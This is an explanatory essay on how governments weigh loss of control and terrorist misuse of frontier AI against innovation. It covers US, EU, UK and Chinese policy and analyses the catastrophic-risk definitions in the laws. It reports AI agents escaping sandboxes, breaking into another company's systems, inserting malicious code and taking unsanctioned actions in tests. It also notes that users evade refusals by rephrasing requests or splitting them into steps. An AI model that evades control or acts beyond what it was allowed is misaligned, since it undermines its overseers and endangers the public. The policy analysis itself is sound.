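# Loss of control and terrorist misuse as grounds for AI regulation: how regulators weigh innovation against public protection

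## The two risks and the goal they compete with

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements through which governments oversee the most capable artificial intelligence models. Governments often give two reasons for it: people may lose control of an AI system, and terrorists may use one to kill or destroy on a large scale. The same governments want AI development to flourish, and a rule strict enough to reduce either danger will usually cause delays, add expense or keep a product off the market. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers (the companies that train the models), the balance may be about to shift. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in early December that the Republicans who have led Congress for two years focused mostly on innovation rather than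 safeguards, and that the incoming Democratic majority intends to change this.

### Models, agents and safeguards

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, writing computer code or analysing images. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, and laws usually identify it by the amount of computing power used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers make one. They first train the model on an immense quantity of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that record the strength of the connections inside it. Developers then refine the model with further training, for instance by rewarding answers that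 human raters prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies attempt it, and a regulator can identify most of them.

Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and they often cannot explain a particular output or predict a particular failure. Inspectors therefore have to test a model, rather than check its design as they would a bridge's, and tests can miss problems.

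An AI agent is an AI system that acts with little human supervision. Developers build one by adding software that lets a model plan and use tools, so that it can run code, browse the internet or make payments. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's bad action takes effect at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. That figure is now outdated. A year later, the Associated Press described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems independently and have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised.

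Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. Developers can build them into the model by filtering hazardous material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse certain requests. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, monitoring for suspicious accounts, and a "sandbox" that restricts which files and networks an agent can access. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several. Users have got past refusals, for example, by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps that each look innocent.

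Most of the safeguards around a model depend on it running on computers the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model privately and retrain it until it stops refusing. Nobody can recall the files once thousands of strangers have copied them. Hosting sites can take their copies down, which will deter a casual user, but a determined one will find another copy or already have one. The developer also cannot force a repair on every copy, or cut off users by closing their accounts, because they don't need accounts to run the model privately.

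Open release also has benefits. Researchers can examine the model, small firms can adapt it to a neglected language or a specialist trade, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, restricting a closed model may delay the free release of a similar one by only about a year.

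### Two causal chains

In terrorist misuse, a person who intends harm gains access to a capable model, gets help that would otherwise have been slower or harder to obtain, and carries out an attack. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorts dangers by features such as intent and the source of the harm. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks as intentional and driven by humans, with a direct path from a model that has the relevant knowledge, through the release of a weapon, to mass injury and death.

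Chin also classes the model in this chain as competent. This is awkward for a regulator because the model has done what its user asked, without malfunctioning, and the knowledge it supplied may be the same knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs. Outside AI, an attacker must still get equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult laboratory work, and experts disagree about how far these obstacles still hold back a novice.

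Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives it the opportunity. It might, for example, be able to conceal its actions from monitors or copy itself to other computers. Its opportunity depends on what people connect it to and what they permit it to do there.

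The propensity is harder to picture, since a program has no malice. It can arise because developers train a model on examples and measurable goals, and the model may learn a pattern that is close to the one they intended but not the same. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or users intend, whether or not it is conscious. The concern is with a misaligned system that is far more capable than the agent in the game and has access to a power grid, or to the computers on which its developer trains the next model.

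The term also has wider and narrower uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. It made this judgment before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The report's definition also leaves aside a slower process, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their control weakens without any system resisting them.

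The two chains require rules at different points. A regulator can address misuse by limiting who gets access to a model and what help the model gives. Companies can verify customers' identities, block questions about weapons, close suspicious accounts and guard the model's weights against theft. Chin lists measures of this kind for intentional harms. A government can also act further down the chain, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

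These measures target outsiders and do little about a system that goes wrong before any outsider has used it. Developers use their own models internally, sometimes well before release. Rules against loss of control therefore have to cover how a company's staff build and test systems, what permissions they give agents, and whether anyone can halt an agent mid-task. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to preserve the technical means to stop a model from processing requests, reduce its computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut it down.

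The two risks also begin at different times. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to give the US government access to certain models up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). A check at that point works fairly well against misuse by customers, because that danger begins when they get access, but much less well against loss of control, because the model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

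The two risks overlap somewhat. A person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight, and hacking skill would be equally useful to a criminal and an uncontrolled agent. Open weights weaken both sets of rules because the developer can't screen users or shut the model down. Some instruments therefore address both risks. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and it lists cyber, biological and chemical threats as areas that need safeguards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026).

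### What governments mean by innovation

Governments use "innovation" to mean several goals that do not always go together. The most obvious is new products. Another is national advantage. The June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026) makes it policy to promote "AI innovation and security" and refers to America's "global AI dominance". Sometimes the word means little more than freedom from compliance costs. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a plan to remove "onerous regulations" and an order against costly and inconsistent state rules among the president's achievements.

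Productivity is easier to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews studies in which AI usually raised output on particular tasks by 20 to 60 per cent under controlled conditions, and by 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. Economists still dispute how much these gains on tasks add up to across an economy. Scientific gains are even harder to estimate in advance. The Genesis Mission, a US government programme that joins scientific data to AI, aims at breakthroughs in medicine, energy and materials, but Converge Digest pointed out that the order behind it sets no quantitative scientific outcomes.

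Entry by new firms can conflict with the other goals. The cost of training already keeps most companies from developing frontier models, and a fixed compliance cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. Many newcomers can afford to start only from an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. Restricting open weights might therefore protect the lead of a country's biggest developers while shutting out potential rivals. Whether a rule "harms innovation" may have different answers for leading developers and for new firms.

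Innovation can also help protect the public. An AI system that finds software flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's owner, who can then repair them. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches for such flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. AI may also speed up outbreak detection and the development of vaccines and drugs, including those a country would need after a biological attack. A rule that delays a model or limits its use can therefore delay defenders too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly broad restrictions could weaken national security in this way.

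This is a good argument against careless rules, but it does not show that early release favours defenders. A hospital or a power company needs to be sure that a tool works before relying on it, while an attacker can fail and try again. In biology, one study cited in the same review suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Safeguards can also help innovation, because people are slow to adopt a technology when they read about its accidents and abuses.

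The choice is hard because the technology develops faster than the evidence about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

### Who decides

Legislatures write the binding duties. In the United States, both Congress and the states can do this, and California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would replace these state laws with federal rules, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Presidents and prime ministers can act faster by issuing orders or making agreements with companies, though a successor can quickly undo an order.

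Agencies decide how general duties apply in particular cases. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official in the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Office of the European Commission oversees general-purpose models and can request documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the scientific review of the same name, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026.

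AI safety and security institutes are state bodies that test advanced models and develop better ways to test them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. The American one has examined models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It has had three names since 2023. The latest replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to adopt as the term for the same technology. Courts usually become involved last, to decide what a statute means, whether an agency has exceeded its powers, or who must pay for a harm.

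In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI, and in November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit, where the British and American institutes began. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Trump rescinded Biden's order when he returned to office in 2025, then signed his own in June 2026. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Congressional Research Service, notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and the White House accord followed in September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) interprets the result as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. By 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed whether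 federal rules should displace state rules.

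## Stating the reasons for acting or holding back

Governments usually explain why they are regulating frontier AI, and often why they are not. People can later use a specific reason to judge the decision. If a governor says that a law exists to prevent mass-casualty attacks, people can ask whether it covers the models that could assist one, and whether the burden it imposes is reasonable for that purpose. They can check much less if the governor promises only "balance".

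### California

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have set up a state board to oversee frontier models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom still agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that a state has no role in regulating national security risks.

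Newsom objected to SB 1047's method. The bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to train them, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider where a system was used, so strict standards would apply even to a large system's most basic functions. He wanted any rule to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

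The risk of aiming a rule at the wrong models is a serious reason to hold back. Such a rule wastes the state's enforcement effort and the companies' money, and people who believe it protects them may stop asking for a better one. By Newsom's count, California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a mistake there would be expensive.

Newsom's objection about where a system is used suits some harms much better than others. For discrimination, it matters a great deal whether software is screening job applicants or drafting emails. The setting matters little for terrorist misuse, because the attacker chooses the use and answering a chemistry question is one of a chatbot's most basic functions. It also matters little if a system escapes control inside the developer's own offices before release. Newsom named neither risk in his veto message, writing instead of "catastrophic harm" and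 "threats", general terms that make the mismatch harder to see. His point about small models is a reason to cover more models rather than none. Wiener, in a statement on the California State Senate website, called the veto a missed opportunity that left everyone less safe.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets up a channel for reporting critical incidents. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), he said that AI experts had written a report at his request on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and that it gave the state a roadmap. By his own account, he now had the evidence he lacked in 2024. His other reason was that the federal government had no comprehensive policy. He wrote that California could offer a model in the meantime, and that if Congress later adopted standards at least as protective, the state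 should align its law with them so that businesses did not face duplicate requirements.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it uses the kind of size threshold he had criticised in his veto message. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Its lighter duties probably did more to persuade him to sign than any change in how it selects models.

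### The US federal government

President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports from the developers of certain powerful models. Its definitions included both risks among its examples of what made a model dangerous, describing them as helping non-experts make CBRN weapons and evading human control through deception. Biden argued that the country could not enjoy the benefits of AI without reducing its risks, which he said also included fraud, discrimination and the displacement of workers.

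In January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that an overly restrictive approach would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The administration set out its reasons most fully in July, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump argued in its opening pages that AI could reshape the global balance of power, and that national security therefore required the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

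On this view, delay is also dangerous. If a rival government will build the most capable systems anyway, American restraint only changes who has them first. The United States would then have less wealth and fewer tools for dealing with a stronger opponent. Anyone who thinks that China is close behind and that a lead is very valuable will find this argument hard to dismiss.

The administration still treated misuse as a risk. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the plan for recognising that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, wrote that these risks included cyberattacks and CBRN or explosive weapons, but found that most of the plan's safety measures were guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary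 Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but still gave it the job of testing for weapons and cyber risks (House Science Committee, 2026).

Trump was much more dismissive of loss of control. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slower pace, he posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also claimed only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He likened the warnings to those about climate change, which he also considers a hoax. He defended AI on economic grounds, predicting that it would drive more growth than oil, gold or the internet had, according to Babel's *Trump called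 fears about the development of AI a hoax*, and he added that his administration already had enormous criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies.

The last claim is the most substantial, because a new statute may add little beyond paperwork if the government can already stop a dangerous product. The government had already used such power to temporarily ban one of Anthropic's more advanced models. But these powers give companies little warning of what the government will forbid. They also work only if the president recognises the danger, and a president who thinks AI takeover is a hoax has little reason to look for early signs of it.

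The posts also did not address terrorist misuse, although Trump's Action Plan treats weapons risks as real. They seem inconsistent with that month's White House accord on monitoring models' alignment. Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, telling NBC that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reported. He was disputing the timing of a law, which is closer to Newsom's position in 2024 than to Trump's.

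### The European Union

The opening article of the EU's AI Act lists several purposes: a better-functioning single market, wider use of trustworthy AI, protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Loss of control and weapons appear in a recital on the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models. Recitals explain a law's purposes but do not create duties. This one lists, without ranking them, models that lower the barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, unintended problems of control, models that copy themselves, major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes.

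Since then the EU has been trying to make its rules cheaper to follow. In 2026 it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, one of a series of packages meant to simplify EU law. According to Il Foglio's *What Von der Leyen said in her State of the Union address* (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called reviving the economy the top priority and told the European Parliament in September that twelve such packages should save about 17 billion euros a year in administrative costs. That estimate covers many areas of law, so it doesn't show how much the AI Act costs.

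The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers both loss of control and CBRN uplift in much more detail than the Act. Schwab and colleagues explain that the omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity, so it binds only the companies that sign it.

In the same speech, von der Leyen warned that models now in development would allow hacking on a scale nobody had thought possible, and that adversaries would soon have them. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reported that she then discussed models that help build better versions of themselves, citing agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code. She promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down, and to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluation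 and early warning.

Von der Leyen saw no conflict between slowing frontier AI and European prosperity, because she expected Europe to gain mainly by using AI in its hospitals, factories and energy grids. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, quote her saying that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier she had called European AI essential to the continent's independence. If her current view is right, Europe loses little from slower frontier development, since hospitals have years of work to do with existing models. The delay would also fall mostly on American companies, which makes it easier for a European leader to recommend. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, warned that Europe still needs enough technical depth of its own to keep any advantage in applying AI.

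Other critics doubted that the policy matched the warning. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening its digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control, a question von der Leyen had not addressed.

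### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's government set out its "pro-innovation approach" in a white paper in March 2023. The white paper proposed relying on existing regulators and a set of shared principles, because ministers feared that early legislation would be rigid and soon out of date. In a speech that October, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and help terrorists cause destruction on a larger scale. He also said that humanity might lose control of AI altogether, though he considered this an extreme and very unlikely case. But he declined to rush into regulation, arguing that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it does not yet understand and should first learn to test the models.

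This is a coherent reason for holding back, provided that the government uses the test results to decide whether to regulate. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute's staff continued to work on loss of control, and in July 2026 it reported nineteen cases in which agents took unsanctioned action during its tests. Yet according to Schwab and colleagues, the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. They also found that Britain's only two binding instruments on general-purpose AI each applied to a single sector. The government had promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, and in December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians called for binding rules. Sunak's argument that too little was known to regulate weakens with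 each year of testing, since officials now know much more than they did in 2023.

China's government formally gives development and security equal weight, a principle it wrote into its 2023 measures on generative AI. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials did not have to choose between the two terms, as British officials did. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised a year later. The framework warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people.

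The argument for pairing the two goals is that each serves the other. A disaster would set the industry back, and a country with a weak industry would depend on foreigners for the tools to protect itself. But the framework is guidance, and the binding measures of 2023 deal with terrorism mainly by barring AI services from promoting it, rather than from helping with an attack. Chinese officials also count political stability as part of security, so a rule justified on security grounds may have nothing to do with loss of control or terrorist misuse.

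### Twenty middle powers

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions in this position, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and recorded which risks were named in each provision of the laws, guidance, strategies and bills they had published by 30 July 2026. Among the provisions on assessing large-scale risks, loss of control and CBRN uplift each appeared in eleven, threats to democracy or manipulation of society in fifteen, and fundamental rights and cyber risks in 21 each. The survey's percentages imply a little over 60 such provisions in total, so loss of control and CBRN uplift each appear in roughly one in six.

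The gap is wider for outright prohibitions. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, only one concerned CBRN. Somewhat more concerned loss of control, but most of those were in ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates. Across the survey, only 22 per cent of provisions were in binding law.

These counts are low even though the researchers automatically included any provision that addressed either of the two risks, which they did for no other risk. However, they left out defence and national security instruments, where a government might well put rules about weapons, so the CBRN figure in particular may understate official concern.

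The counts also don't show which risks governments fear most. Much of the language in these rules comes from data protection law, which already existed and was written to protect individual rights. South Korea has binding duties on developers, but its main AI law names no catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues observe that many of these governments find it more pressing to get a fair share of the benefits, through access to computing power, skills and models that work in local languages. For them, "innovation" means catching up, and slower progress at the frontier might help them do that.

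### Where stated reasons go wrong

Some reasons are too vague to test. China's "equal emphasis" on development and security doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict, and neither does Newsom's "balance." The survey of middle powers shows how much wording matters even when governments have the same danger in mind. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. In New South Wales, officials must ask whether a system can be shut down without resistance. An inspector can test this by trying to shut the system down, but nobody can establish that a system will never deceive anyone.

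A government may also use the urgency of one risk to justify a rule aimed at another. Von der Leyen warned that hostile states would soon have powerful hacking tools, then proposed that Western laboratories slow their work on self-improving models. The slowdown might reduce the chance of losing control of such a model, but it would do little about a hostile state that already had its own. Repairing Europe's software would protect better against that danger. Her plans for joint work on AI security address the hacking threat more directly.

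Reasons for holding back, like reasons for acting, apply more strongly to some rules than to others. Competition with China is a reason to avoid rules that slow the training of new models. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, because the filter has little effect on how quickly new models are developed. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for supervising AI agents but poor evidence for screening customers, because it involved no terrorists. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler used it appropriately when they cited it, as WLRN reported, in support of a bill asking for federal guidelines on how to track and control AI agents.

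Finally, officials like to claim that safety and innovation never conflict. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office said the law would both boost innovation and protect the public. The law does offer innovators a plan for a public computing cluster, but that is a separate programme and does not remove the burden of the safety duties. A year earlier, Newsom himself had rejected SB 1047 partly because it might curtail innovation. Trump avoids the conflict by denying that there is any danger to weigh against growth. Neither Newsom nor Trump tells the public how much delay or expense he would accept for a given reduction in risk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more candid when he backed a slower pace in September 2026. He admitted that slowing down would have a downside and said it was worth accepting,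 though he did not say how large it would be.

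## Defining the harm and the developers covered

A law against catastrophic harm has to be specific enough for a company to know which harms to look for and whether the law applies to it. American legislators have largely settled on defining catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and a short list of causes, and on selecting developers by the computing power they use and the money they earn or spend. Both definitions leave out cases that many people would expect them to cover.

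### Catastrophic risk in American law

The usual wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property damage and losses of over $1 billion. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

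- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an attack that killed ten people and badly injured 45 would qualify, while one that killed 40 and injured nobody would not. Property can be intangible, so stolen data could count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

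Because the definition concerns a risk, it applies even if nobody has died, and developers have to anticipate harm. It also covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a company has to consider models that only its own staff use and the chance that someone will steal a model's weights.

The minimum size of harm keeps the law from becoming a general duty to prevent every misuse of a chatbot. Other laws already deal with fraud and defective products, and a developer that had to assess every small harm might give the large ones less attention. But any minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and the single-incident condition can exclude a large loss spread across many victims. If an AI agent stole $20 million from each of 100 companies, the total loss would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that there had been 100 incidents, each far below the minimum.

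The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, repeats most of California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Under California's law, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or evades control, so helping a human hacker is not enough. GNET (2026), the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes a small group of fairly unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. If people directed that attack throughout, California's definition would exclude it, however large the loss. The FRONTIER Act might cover a similar attack that did enough damage, because the models helped build the hackers' tools. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a court might have to decide whether a program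 for stealing records is one.

The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". A company in California might argue that coaching a beginner through elementary steps is not expert-level help. Under the federal wording, all that would matter is whether the public could already get that help.

### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks posed by information that people can already get in a "substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a general-purpose model. Legislators added this exclusion late, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

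A good argument for the exclusion is that an attacker gains almost nothing when a model repeats an encyclopaedia's description of a nerve agent, while blocking the answer would mainly hinder legitimate users such as chemistry students. The exclusion roughly reflects what researchers call "uplift", which is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with other available means, such as internet search.

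It is hard to decide what counts as a similar form. Suppose the steps for making a weapon are scattered across a dozen journal articles, and a model assembles them into one procedure and corrects a mistake. The developer could point out that almost every fact was public, but a regulator could reply that nobody had published the procedure, and the word "form" seems to support the regulator's reading. The exclusion fits even less well when a user describes a failed attempt and the model works out what went wrong, because published sources can't diagnose a particular user's attempt. Developers will apply their own interpretation first, because they carry out the risk assessments.

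The phrase "other than a foundation model" prevents a company from excusing a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot would give the same one. Without it, each careless release would lower the standard for the next. The FRONTIER Act keeps the phrase in its exclusion but omits it from its new wording about weapons, which requires only that assistance be "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a free, downloadable open-weight model is publicly available and so falls outside the definition before the exclusion is considered. Congress could close this gap by repeating the phrase there.

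Two other exclusions cover lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York began with a different standard from California's. The RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same casualty and damage figures, causes and exclusions as California.

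In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those in the other two states. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, gives large developers another year to publish a safety framework. The shared wording saves developers work because they can use much of the same risk assessment in all three states, but it also repeats any gap in California's definition in the other two laws.

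The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses the AI Act's definition of a "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

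The American definition has no counterpart to harmful manipulation. A European regulator could also act on a danger likely to kill 30 people, which would be too few under SB 53. This gives developers less certainty, because they cannot rule out a harm by counting its likely victims. But the EU's definition also has a limit, because a danger that much older models pose to the same degree is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced ones.

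### Three cases

If a man used a chatbot to help him design a vehicle bomb and choose a target, and the bomb killed 150 people, the attack would fall outside California's definition, even though the death toll is three times what the definition requires. Such a toll is plausible, since the truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people.

The definition does not cover the bombing because conventional explosives are not on its list of weapons. The other parts of the definition do not apply either. A human carried out the murders, so the model did not commit an unsupervised crime, and it did what its user wanted, so it did not evade his control. If he tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, a regulator might argue that it evaded its developer's control, but the man was the one who got around the safeguards. The bombing would still not be covered if he had killed 1,000 people.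 It would be covered if he had added radioactive material, which would make the bomb a radiological weapon, or if an unsupervised agent had arranged the bombing by itself, because the agent's conduct would then count as murder.

The FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons but not explosives, so it has the same gap. In Europe, a developer might have to consider the bombing as a risk to public security, but only if the danger is specific to the most advanced models, which is doubtful for a weapon as old as a truck bomb.

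A group with no trained chemist might use expert help from a model to make a chemical agent and release it in a railway station, killing or seriously injuring 80 people. This attack would fit the definition, and it is the kind legislators had in mind. The developer could still argue that the model had only repeated public information or had not materially contributed. Those arguments would be strong if the group had copied a published recipe, but weak if the model had spent weeks correcting the group's mistakes.

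If the same weapon had injured only 30 people, the attack itself would be too small to meet the definition. That should not much reassure a developer assessing a model before release, because the model's help would be equally dangerous whether there were 30 victims or 80, and the difference may depend on the station's ventilation.

An agent might escape its sandbox during a test, break into another company's computers and copy files without hurting anyone. This would resemble the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent would have evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so its conduct would fit the definition in two ways. But the harm would be too small to qualify unless the damage and lost property exceeded $1 billion.

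The escape may still reveal a catastrophic risk. It is good evidence that the agent can evade control, so the developer has to consider what the same agent could do inside a hospital network or a power company. The developer could reply that stealing test data is a long way from killing 50 people, and the dispute over whether the larger danger is "material" could last a long time. A separate definition of safety incidents determines whether the developer must report the escape.

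### Terrorism as a category of its own

None of these American definitions mentions terrorism, which Heath (2026) argues in *Closing the Gap* is a common mistake. Neither the EU's code nor the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat terrorism as a separate risk, though OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists among the people who might seek weapons of mass destruction. Britain's AI Security Institute names criminal misuse but not violent extremism.

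Heath worries that people who do not name a risk will not test for it regularly. The three companies prohibit terrorist uses in their policies, and some have tested how their models handle extremist requests. But apart from one-off academic exercises, Heath found no benchmark devoted to terrorism and violent extremism until the organisation Tech Against Terrorism announced one in July 2026. He wants regular tests by specialists, a system for companies and governments to share intelligence about terrorists' use of AI, and permanent units on the subject inside bodies such as the EU AI Office. A terrorism category would cover the vehicle bomb as well as recruitment, propaganda and the choice of targets.

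Rules on CBRN weapons and cyberattacks arguably already cover the worst things a terrorist could do with a model, without anyone having to establish a motive. A developer can see that a user wants to make a nerve agent, but often cannot tell whether the user is a terrorist, an extortionist or an angry former employee, and the danger to the public is the same. The evidence of terrorists' success with AI is also disputed. Heath acknowledges that some scholars consider their use of it experimental and the risk overstated, though he disagrees. GNET found that extremists were well behind cybercriminals in the scale and sophistication of their AI use.

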